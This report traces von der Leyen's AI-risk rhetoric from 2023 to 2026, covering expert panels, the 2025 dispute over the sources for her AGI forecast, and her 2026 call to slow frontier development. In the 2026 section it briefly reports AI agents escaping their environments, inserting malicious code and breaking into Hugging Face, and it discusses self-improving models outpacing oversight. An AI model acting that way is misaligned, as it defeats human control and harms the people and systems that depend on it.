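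The panel covers benefits as well as risks, as von der Leyen had asked, and gives relevant but non-prescriptive advice, a restriction clearly modelled on the IPCC. It differs from her proposal in two respects. Members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and represent no company or government, so the technology industry has no seats of its own. The Assembly also limited the panel's work to non-military AI, whereas von der Leyen had introduced her proposals by noting that AI had both civilian and military uses. Extinction risks from weapons would therefore largely fall outside its remit.

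The UN's own advisers had recommended such a panel, and many governments supported it, as did the EU. Von der Leyen's speech was one of several calls for it, and the Assembly's mandate for the panel did not include the extinction warning.

#### The EU's own experts

The AI Act also created a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, which had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission. The panel is European, so it does not fulfil a promise of a global body. Unlike the two international bodies, however, it can formally alert the AI Office that a model may pose systemic risk, and the Office can then investigate. Its members must be independent of AI developers, which rules out the company seats von der Leyen had wanted.

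Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Huw Price helped to found, and Moës has led The Future Society. People who spent years urging politicians to take extinction risk seriously now advise the EU's regulator. However, they were selected for expertise that the Act required, and there is no evidence that the speech played a part.

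By October 2026 the EU was also supporting a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Monitoring goes beyond von der Leyen's 2023 request for a panel to inform governments.

| Promise in the speech | Outcome by December 2026 | Evidence of a link to the extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
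| Adopt the AI Act quickly | In force since August 2024; powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | None in the law. It covers loss of control, in words taken from the Bletchley and G7 texts |
| Open supercomputers to start-ups | EuroHPC rules changed in June 2024; 19 AI Factories selected | The regulation cites the speech, but not the warning |
| Obtain early voluntary commitments | G7 code in October 2023; over 100 companies signed AI Pact pledges in September 2024 | None. Both schemes began before the Statement appeared |
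| Create a global scientific panel | International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026; 40-member UN panel appointed in 2026 | Sunak quoted the warning when he proposed the panel behind the report; no known link to von der Leyen's speech |

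## The 2025 dispute over the evidence behind the President's AI claims

When von der Leyen quoted the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, anyone could look up the sentence and its signatories. In May 2025 she told a conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, but gave no source. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, asked the Commission for one. The Commission's answer prompted an open letter from scientists and a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions.

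### From extinction to acceleration

By then von der Leyen had stopped talking about extinction. In July 2024, on the day Parliament elected her to a second term, she published political guidelines for the next five years. She credited the AI Act with making the technology safer and said Europe should now focus on becoming a leader in AI innovation. She promised AI Factories within 100 days, a strategy for getting industry and public services to use AI, and a European research council for AI that would pool resources as CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, does. Her priorities did not include the risk of extinction, which experts she had quoted ten months earlier called a global priority.

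On 11 February 2025, von der Leyen spoke in Paris at the AI Action Summit, part of the series of meetings that began at Bletchley Park. The published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, describes safety mainly as work already under way. She said past summits had laid the groundwork and this one was for action. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, then promised to cut red tape. She also announced €50 billion to add to €150 billion pledged by investors and industry. The AFP report in Fortune, *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), included her line that the AI race was "far from over" in its headline.

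She opened her Paris speech by saying that three new generations of more powerful models had appeared in just over a year. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she added, without saying who expected this. In 2023 she had used the speed of AI development to argue for guiding it while there was still time, but in Paris she used it to argue for investing before other countries pulled further ahead. She did not mention extinction or the possibility that people might lose control of such models.

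The same expectation appeared that April in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which said the next generation of frontier models would probably bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", according to Shrishak and Birhane (2025) in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

Von der Leyen opened her September 2025 State of the Union address with "Europe is in a fight" (*2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She presented European AI as necessary for the continent's independence, useful in fields from healthcare to defence, and worth large investments in computing power. She discussed one digital danger at length, the effect of social media on children, and promised a panel of experts on it. She did not repeat the extinction warning she had read to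 the same chamber two years earlier.

### The claim in the budget speech

The disputed remark came on 20 May 2025 at the annual EU budget conference, where von der Leyen argued for a more flexible long-term budget after 2027. The current budget had 90 per cent of its funds allocated from the start, and less than 4 per cent was flexible. AI is her first example of the problem this caused in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She said that when the EU negotiated that budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year".

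She gave roughly the same date as in Paris, but said "we expect" instead of "some expect". In 2023 she had attributed the extinction warning to experts, while the Commission's post on X, as Felienne quoted it, had not. This time the President herself dropped the attribution, so listeners could reasonably take the forecast as the Commission's own.

Von der Leyen hardly needed the claim about human-level reasoning to justify keeping money in reserve. She went on to say that it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, which runs to 2034. That uncertainty is reason enough for a reserve, whether human-level reasoning arrives in 2026 or 2050. Her other example was natural disasters, and she said that nobody could predict where or when the next one would strike.

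### The Commission's four sources

The ICCL filed an access-to-documents request for the evidence, and about three months later the Commission replied to Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the organisation. According to *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), published by the Italian news site L'Indipendente, the reply referred to professional knowledge within the Commission's services and to scientific literature. It named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI.

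Bengio, Amodei and Altman had signed the Statement on AI Risk, but Huang had not. All four had made public forecasts before the speech. The table gives a well-known one from each, though the Commission may have relied on other forecasts.

| Person | Forecast | Year he made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Superhuman AI probably in 5 to 20 years | 2023 |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" possibly as early as 2026, but perhaps much later | 2024 |
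| Altman | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 2024 |
| Huang | AI able to pass any human test within five years | 2024 |

These four forecasts concern different things, and some go well beyond approaching human reasoning. Only Amodei's includes the year von der Leyen gave, as the early end of a range. Together, the forecasts support the claim that several prominent people expected very capable AI within a decade or two, and that one of them thought it might come by 2026. Von der Leyen's statement, "We expect this to happen already next year", was much more definite.

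### The open letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America. Within four days the letter had more than 200.

The scientists called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' remarks as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology". They feared that repeating such claims would damage the Commission's credibility, feed a speculative bubble and make Commission staff worse at judging what AI companies told them. According to *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a report by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, they also wanted the Commission to scrutinise companies' marketing and seek impartial scientific evidence.

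The worry about Commission staff mattered most in practice. By then the Commission was supervising OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act while relying on their chief executives to tell it how fast AI was advancing. An institution that accepts a chief executive's forecast without checking it may also accept his company's assessment of its own models.

The signatories were less fair about the sources. Their letter attributed the claim to Amodei, Huang and Altman, but in that passage it omitted Bengio, whom the Commission had also named. This made the evidence look more commercial than it was. L'Indipendente named all four and made the defensible point that three of them had a financial interest in high expectations.

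A week later Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, described the burdens they thought such speculation imposed. The EU plans to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres used 48 per cent of the electricity around Dublin in 2023 and 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The Commission's own chatbot project would cost about €7 million over three years. These burdens are real, but few of them depend on the claim about human reasoning. A government that expected AI to improve only slowly might still want more data centres, and the chatbot is an office tool. The forecast matters more for the gigafactories, because the case for building machines to train the largest models depends on those models becoming much more capable.

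A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, but saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should prepare for different scenarios. This is a sensible way to plan a budget and matches the rest of von der Leyen's argument, but it poorly describes the disputed sentence, in which she gave one date and no alternatives. The spokesperson could have made the narrower point that to "approach" human reasoning is a weaker claim than to reach human level. The Commission does not appear to have corrected the speech.

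### The ChatGPT link

A few days after the letter, the ICCL raised a second objection to the Commission's reply. One of the web addresses in the reply contained a reference to ChatGPT, which often adds such a tag to links it provides. The tag stays in the address when someone copies it. On 14 November the ICCL complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI in a public document without disclosing it. The ICCL thought this might also breach the Commission's own guidelines, which tell staff not to put AI-generated text into official communications.

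A tagged link shows that someone probably found a page through ChatGPT. It does not show that ChatGPT wrote the reply or that the source was wrong. If an official used a chatbot to look for sources after the ICCL's request arrived, some of the evidence may have been gathered to justify the speech afterwards, and the speechwriters may have relied on something else, or on nothing in particular. The tag is not enough to establish this, because the official could equally have copied the link from notes made before the speech.

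The Commission responded that staff had clear guidelines, updated that May, and always kept human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. "We have our own GPT tool," the spokesperson said, but that did not explain why the document contained a link from OpenAI's public service. Shrishak wanted public bodies to disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, even where staff had checked the result. The European Ombudsman had earlier made the more limited suggestion that the Commission examine whether to tell people when an AI system had helped prepare a reply to them.

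The complaint has no known outcome. In May 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, told a parliamentary committee about three continuing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned technical standards for the AI Act, the use of AI by outside experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the Act and its Code of Practice. None was about the ChatGPT link. Her office handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025 and opened 492 inquiries, so it may never have investigated this one.

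### Are company forecasts evidence?

A chief executive who says that human-level AI is close may be trying to attract investors, recruit staff or persuade a government to build data centres, which is a reason to discount his forecast. But he also knows things outsiders do not, such as how well his unreleased models perform and how much computing power he has ordered. His forecast is therefore weak evidence that needs checking against the views of people with less to gain.

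The signatories contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof". Asking for evidence is fair, but nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive. Calling the forecast inaccurate in November 2025 was also a prediction, because the year von der Leyen named had not yet begun.

The Commission could have consulted better sources. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. This is a much harder standard than approaching human reasoning, but the 50 per cent date was close to the one von der Leyen had dismissed as outdated. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* would have suited her purpose even better. Its experts thought that slow, rapid and extremely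 rapid progress were all possible. Quoting that to budget officials would have supported a flexible budget without committing her to a date.

AI's reasoning improved very quickly. In July 2025, four months before the letter, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 an OpenAI system disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old "unit distance" conjecture, about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics, according to the technology news site Futurism. That October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported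 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

Performance on everyday research work was less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

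Von der Leyen's forecast held up well if "human reasoning" means solving hard problems with clear answers, since AI had surpassed most human experts in mathematics by the end of 2026. The forecast looks too early if the phrase means doing everything a competent researcher does in an afternoon. She never defined the phrase, which makes the forecast hard to refute and limits the credit she can take for it.

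The signatories were wrong to dismiss the prospect, but that does not invalidate their complaint about procedure. One nearly accurate forecast does not show that executives are reliable, since people remember successful predictions and forget the others. In May 2025, the Commission's only grounds for expecting this forecast to do well were the claims of people who wanted it believed. If it had cited a range of independent views, it would have had a better defence in November and no need to explain away its President's words.

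### What the episode shows about the 2023 speech

The disclosure shows that by 2025 the Commission considered statements by Altman and Amodei acceptable support for a public claim by its President. That makes it somewhat easier to believe that company leaders' views carried weight with her advisers in 2023. It does not show that either man suggested the quotation, and none of this is evidence of how the Statement on AI Risk got into the 2023 address. The budget speech came 20 months later, in a different term of office and on a different subject, and different people may have prepared it.

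The objection to the sources also applies less well to the earlier speech. If everyone with a commercial interest were removed, the Center for AI Safety's list would still include Hinton, Bengio and many other academics, while the Commission's 2025 list would include only Bengio.

Unlike the Statement, von der Leyen's 2025 claim was also a forecast that events could test. The Statement gave no date, so its signatories could be right without AI reaching any particular level by any particular year.

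Both claims assume, however, that AI may become extremely capable, and this is where the ICCL's supporters disagreed with many people who feared extinction. In their letter, they attributed company leaders' talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, to financial interest. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, points out that less than a month earlier Hinton had signed a petition calling for a ban on developing it. The petition came from the Future of Life Institute, and hundreds of other prominent people signed it. Hinton had no company to promote and wanted to stop companies from developing superintelligence. Scientists disagreed about the technology, and the disagreement was not simply between academics and executives.

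Shrishak's priorities were close to those of the 2023 critics. TechCentral.ie, an Irish trade publication, quoted him on the harms citizens already faced, including "discrimination, privacy-violations, psychological and environmental harms". In 2023 such critics had objected that talk of catastrophe made the industry's products sound powerful. Two years later von der Leyen no longer spoke of catastrophe but still presented AI as powerful, and they objected again, this time with Commission documents to support them.

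Someone could file the same kind of request about the 2023 quotation, but the documents might not contain the answer. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes an inquiry into a request for a text message that the French President had sent von der Leyen about a trade agreement with South American countries. The Commission had decided that it did not have to register the message, and her phone was set to delete messages automatically.

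## The 2026 State of the Union address and the renewed debate on AI risk

In the spring of 2026, as the Commission prepared to enforce the AI Act, two journalists questioned whose idea of risk it was using. Luca Bertuzzi wrote about the staff of the AI Office, and Nicolas Kayser-Bril wrote about von der Leyen's 2023 speech. In her September 2026 State of the Union address, von der Leyen again discussed the dangers of advanced AI and backed a call from company heads to slow its development.

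### The AI Office's safety unit

On 25 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. His article, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, described two schools competing to set the priorities of AI governance. Effective altruists stress humanity's long-term wellbeing and so concentrate on catastrophes, while people from the AI ethics tradition concentrate on human rights. Bertuzzi thought the catastrophe-focused agenda was gaining influence and could affect how the Commission regulates AI companies.

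Officials' views matter because the Office has few staff and a lot of discretion. It decides which developers to question first and what to ask them, so its priorities can shift without any change in the law. An evaluator who spends a month testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent cannot spend that month testing whether it gives women worse medical advice.

Links to the movement are weak evidence of bias by themselves. Its donors have funded much of the research and training on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, so anyone hiring for that skill will find many candidates with such links. A link could be anything from a firm belief that the far future outweighs the present to a past grant or a summer course.

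The rules would also push other officials in the same direction, since even one who had never heard of effective altruism would spend most of the day on the four risks that the Code of Practice requires companies to assess. However, Bertuzzi's question then partly applies to the experts who wrote the Code, some of whom had long worried about extinction. The safety unit also has no say over much of the Act, since national authorities will check most of the software used for hiring, schools and policing.

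Bertuzzi's worry differs from the charge of regulatory capture made in 2023, when critics feared that AI companies would shape the rules. People who fear a catastrophe from AI usually want tighter control of the largest developers, so a company hoping for a lenient regulator would be unlikely to choose them. The two worries overlap in the case of Anthropic, whose early investors included prominent supporters of effective altruism. Officials who share a company's view of the danger may be too ready to trust its account of its own precautions. A public record of the Office's investigations, sorted by type of harm, would be a better test than its employees' biographies.

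### AlgorithmWatch's charge

Three weeks later, on 17 April, Kayser-Bril accused the AI companies themselves. His essay for AlgorithmWatch begins in December 1953, when executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Technology companies still do so, he writes, citing a March 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence that their systems were addictive was too weak.

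Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives describe a future catastrophe, which makes the harm their products already do seem small and makes their companies look like the only ones able to control the danger. By contrast, he notes, even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. He does not insist on a conspiracy. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it, and that politicians and journalists found the story easier to relate to than statistical bias.

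He cites von der Leyen as an example of a politician who accepted the story. In his account, she repeated a warning by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within a few months pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

He is wrong about where the warning came from. Altman and Amodei signed it, but the Center for AI Safety wrote and published it, and many of the other signatories did not sell AI. This weakens his claim that the warning was an industry strategy but does not refute it, because a company can exploit a warning that somebody else wrote.

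He also treats the March 2023 pause letter as the work of executives and takes their failure to pause as a sign of bad faith. This is fair to Musk, who signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later, but not to Altman, who had criticised it. Kayser-Bril adds that Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imagined system of high-speed capsules, in 2013 to block a planned railway in California. That may be a reason to distrust Musk, but it is little reason to distrust Hinton or Bengio.

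He is right that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules in the same passage, although she had asked for a binding law first.

His last charge is partly right, but his dates are wrong. A few months after the speech, the Commission was defending binding duties for the most powerful models against France, Germany and Italy, though its compromise gave some ground. The retreat he describes came later, when the Commission shelved its AI liability directive in 2025 and then proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that led to a delay in the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. By then von der Leyen had stopped talking about extinction and was defending simpler rules as a way to help European companies compete. If she had been using the warning to weaken the law, she would have had the most reason to repeat it then.

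The result partly fits his theory, since the EU postponed rules on present harms, such as biased recruitment software, and kept the rules on catastrophic ones. But the leading AI developers gained less than his argument requires, because the postponed duties fall mainly on companies that make products for employers, schools, hospitals and police forces, while the remaining duties fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Zurich experiments also did not find that reading about extinction made people care less about present harms, although busy ministers may behave differently.

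The tobacco comparison would be stronger if internal documents supported it. Historians know what the cigarette companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of their papers. Nobody has published similar papers in which an AI executive privately dismisses the danger he describes in public. Cigarette makers also had a good reason to deny harm, since admitting it invited lawsuits and regulation. An AI executive has the same reason to deny that his products may be catastrophic, unless he expects the resulting rules to hurt his rivals more.

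### Evian and the call to "pace the frontier"

In June 2026 von der Leyen spoke at the G7 summit in Evian, after US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models. The block mattered to the EU regardless of Anthropic's safety record, because a European company that builds its services on an American model can lose those services through a US government decision, even if EU regulators are satisfied with the model.

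On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted them to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and to seek an antitrust exemption in Washington so they could coordinate. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei coined the phrase "pace the frontier" and that Altman and Musk supported him the same day.

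Amodei's request for an exemption reflects the competitive pressure on each company. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals and hardly reduces the danger, because a rival soon builds what it held back. If all of them slow down together, none loses its place. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A joint slowdown would also benefit the leading companies by making them harder to catch.

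Others rejected the idea within days. Zuckerberg wrote on X on 15 September that competition already gave laboratories an incentive to build safely. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump was largely unreceptive to the warnings, and some US officials and technology executives argued that slowing down could give China an advantage. *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reported that Chinese commentators spoke of Cold War tactics.

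### The AI passage of the 2026 address

Von der Leyen addressed Parliament on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay appeared. She quoted Charles Dickens on the best and the worst of times, and the published *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) calls the present an "age of great possibilities and great perils". According to Rudl, she singled out climate change and AI as the two great problems, whereas in 2023 AI had been one topic among many.

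Von der Leyen called herself an optimist about AI and said that it came with "a balance of possibilities and risks", according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of quotations and initiatives. She argued that Europe would never unlock the possibilities unless it dealt with the risks. This answered trade associations that had criticized her in 2023 on the grounds that safety and economic growth conflict. Her argument is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to trust a diagnostic model, but it is less obviously true of the whole economy, since companies often make money from a technology before anyone has made it safe.

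Von der Leyen warned that more capable models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, Tech Policy Press). She mentioned AI agents that had escaped their environments or inserted malicious code, and called such incidents a small foretaste. She also mentioned developers' alarm after the break-in at Hugging Face that summer.

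Her most serious concern was models that improve themselves. She told members that "CEOs of the most advanced companies" were saying it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. If each generation speeds up development of the next, there is less time for testing as the models become more capable. A fault that evaluators miss in one model may also carry over to the model it helps build.

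"If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," von der Leyen said. She announced that the Commission would bring together the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to pace the frontier. Stanciuc noted that she set no date for the meeting and named no companies.

She also offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Verification means checking that developers keep their promises, for example that they are not secretly training larger models than they have declared. An early-warning system would let one government alert the others when a test or an accident reveals a new danger. Any agreed slowdown would need all three, because each company would want proof that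 its rivals were slowing too.

Most of her remaining proposals were about using AI. The Commission was to present initiatives in November for health, transport, agriculture and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, sectors where she said Europe had the necessary data. She wanted AI to create more value at lower cost and with less energy, and above all to remain under human control.

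### How the passage differed from 2023

| | September 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People she cited | "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" | "CEOs of the most advanced companies" |
| Dangers | Extinction, in a quotation; otherwise unspecified "threats" | Hacking, agents that escape or insert malicious code, self-improving models |
| Evidence | The experts' warning | The chief executives' warning and recent incidents |
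| Request to companies | Follow the principles of the AI Act early | Discuss how public authorities can help them to pace development |
| International work | A global scientific panel and minimum standards | Evaluation, verification and early warning with Canada, the UK and others |
| Europe's role | Leader of a global framework | Partner in managing the risk, and a user of models that others may build |

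In 2023 von der Leyen cited the Statement on AI Risk, which academics as well as company heads had signed. In 2026 she relied on chief executives, ten months after scientists had asked her to stop treating such people's forecasts as evidence. She also overstated the executives' agreement, since Zuckerberg had publicly opposed a slowdown the day before. But she named her source, which she had not done in the disputed budget speech. She could also point to the Hugging Face break-in, where an AI agent had already done something dangerous, as evidence that did not depend on executives' forecasts.

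Von der Leyen's wording is much easier to trace in 2026 than in 2023. When she quoted the Statement in 2023, it had been circulating for fifteen weeks, and she could have found it almost anywhere. Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" was four days old when she used it in 2026, and her speechwriters almost certainly took it from his essay or the discussion that followed. They could have read it in a newspaper, so its use is not evidence that Anthropic lobbied for it.

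Soares and Jahangir do not mention extinction among the dangers in their account of the passage. Even so, the passage was closer to the signatories' concerns than the 2023 speech had been. A system that escapes its environment, or builds a successor nobody fully understands, is a step toward the loss of human control that Bengio thought possible. Von der Leyen described some of the steps that might lead to extinction, which she had left out when she quoted the warning in 2023, but this time she did not state the outcome.

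She also changed her mind about the speed of AI development. In her 2023 speech she did not ask anyone to slow down, and her one new announcement was computing power for start-ups. In 2025 she cited rapid progress as a reason to invest faster. In 2026 she accepted that developers should sometimes move more slowly, which Bengio and the signatories of the pause letter had wanted since the spring of 2023. Pacing is much weaker than a pause, and could mean a few more weeks of testing before each release.

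Von der Leyen also changed her position on Europe's role in AI. In 2025 she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence, but in 2026 she said that Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to be among "the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir called this a major shift. It makes a slowdown easier for her to support, because no European company was leading the race and a slower frontier would give European firms more time to put existing models to use. It is hard to reconcile with the AI gigafactories, which the Commission had presented as places to train advanced models, though they may still be useful for running models and training smaller ones.

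The 2026 speech gave more attention to AI's present harms than the 2023 speech had. It presented AI as a threat to jobs as well as security, according to B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026), a Danish newspaper report. The Commission promised a Quality Jobs Act by the end of the year. Von der Leyen also announced the EU Kids Act, which would ban social media for children under 13 and restrict it for older ones. Soares and Jahangir expected the act to cover AI chatbots as well. Critics in 2023 had complained that she warned of extinction but offered nothing on the harm AI was already doing. In 2026 her binding proposals concerned children and workers, while she addressed the frontier companies with an invitation rather than binding rules.

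### Reactions

No MEP discussed the extinction warning in the 2023 debate. In 2026 they had a proposal to debate, and Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) described their response as mixed. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers were based outside Europe. This seriously limits the plan, but it is also the reason for inviting the companies to talk, since the EU cannot slow American laboratories by itself.

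Safety advocates welcomed her tone but asked for more substance. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, found her "unusually direct" about the risks of advanced models. He thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wanted to know what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. That last question is the hardest for the Commission, because an uncertain test result would justify restricting a system if regulators require proof of safety, but not if they require proof of danger.

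Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Rudl wrote that apocalyptic predictions from people who sell AI products were hard to distinguish from a publicity campaign, and that democratic societies must rein in the companies as well as the technology. He noted that the companies resisted regulation, and that Musk had proposed they check one another's systems.

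The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some of Amodei's requests more than others. Outside evaluators at his company would be a real constraint if someone else chose them and they could publish their findings. An antitrust exemption would mainly help the companies, unless governments attached conditions to it. Von der Leyen's critics would have had less to object to if she had cited independent researchers alongside the executives, as she could have done using Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*.

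Von der Leyen called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory thought it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to deregulate. His objection is strongest for high-risk systems, because the Commission itself had proposed delaying the rules for them. It is weaker for the models she was discussing, because the rules for those had survived and the Commission had begun to enforce them that August.

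Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, saw the invitation to the laboratories as a sign that Europe wanted to help govern frontier risks. She warned that expertise builds on itself, and that Europe would need enough of it in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applied AI. Supervision requires the same expertise, because someone who has never trained a large model will struggle to judge whether a developer's safety tests were thorough.

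Others focused on dependence. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute said the EU now took digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but had not effectively reduced its dependencies. Crider thought Europe recognised that it needed its own infrastructure but behaved as if it could advance only through the largest technology companies. The block on Anthropic's models that June is stronger evidence for their concern than anything in the speech.

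In *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*, published in Fortune on 25 September, Forsdick (2026) reported that European executives of Anthropic and Microsoft had joined the calls for a slowdown. One of them, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland, northern Europe and Israel, called for global cooperation on regulating AI. In 2023 the industry's trade associations had complained that von der Leyen was too gloomy, but by 2026 some of the companies with the most advanced models were gloomier than she was.

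### What the Commission could offer the laboratories

Von der Leyen did not say what support for pacing would involve, but the Commission could use its competition powers. The EU treaties forbid agreements between competitors that limit technical development, and a US antitrust exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. The treaties allow exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, so laboratories that agreed to slow down would have to argue that safer models count as progress. The Commission could tell them in advance whether it accepted that argument, and could demand outside evaluation in return.

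Under the AI Act, the Commission can take a model off the European market, which is a strong threat to a company with many European customers. Stanciuc's report contrasted this power with the mild offer of a discussion.

The Act is less useful against self-improving models because its duties apply to models that companies offer in the EU. A laboratory in California could keep a system for its own researchers and use it to build the next one, and European regulators might not see the system until its successor was on sale. Cooperation with the companies, or with the American government, is the only practical way to check what happens before then. The meeting could therefore help in a way that the Act cannot, provided the companies let evaluators in.
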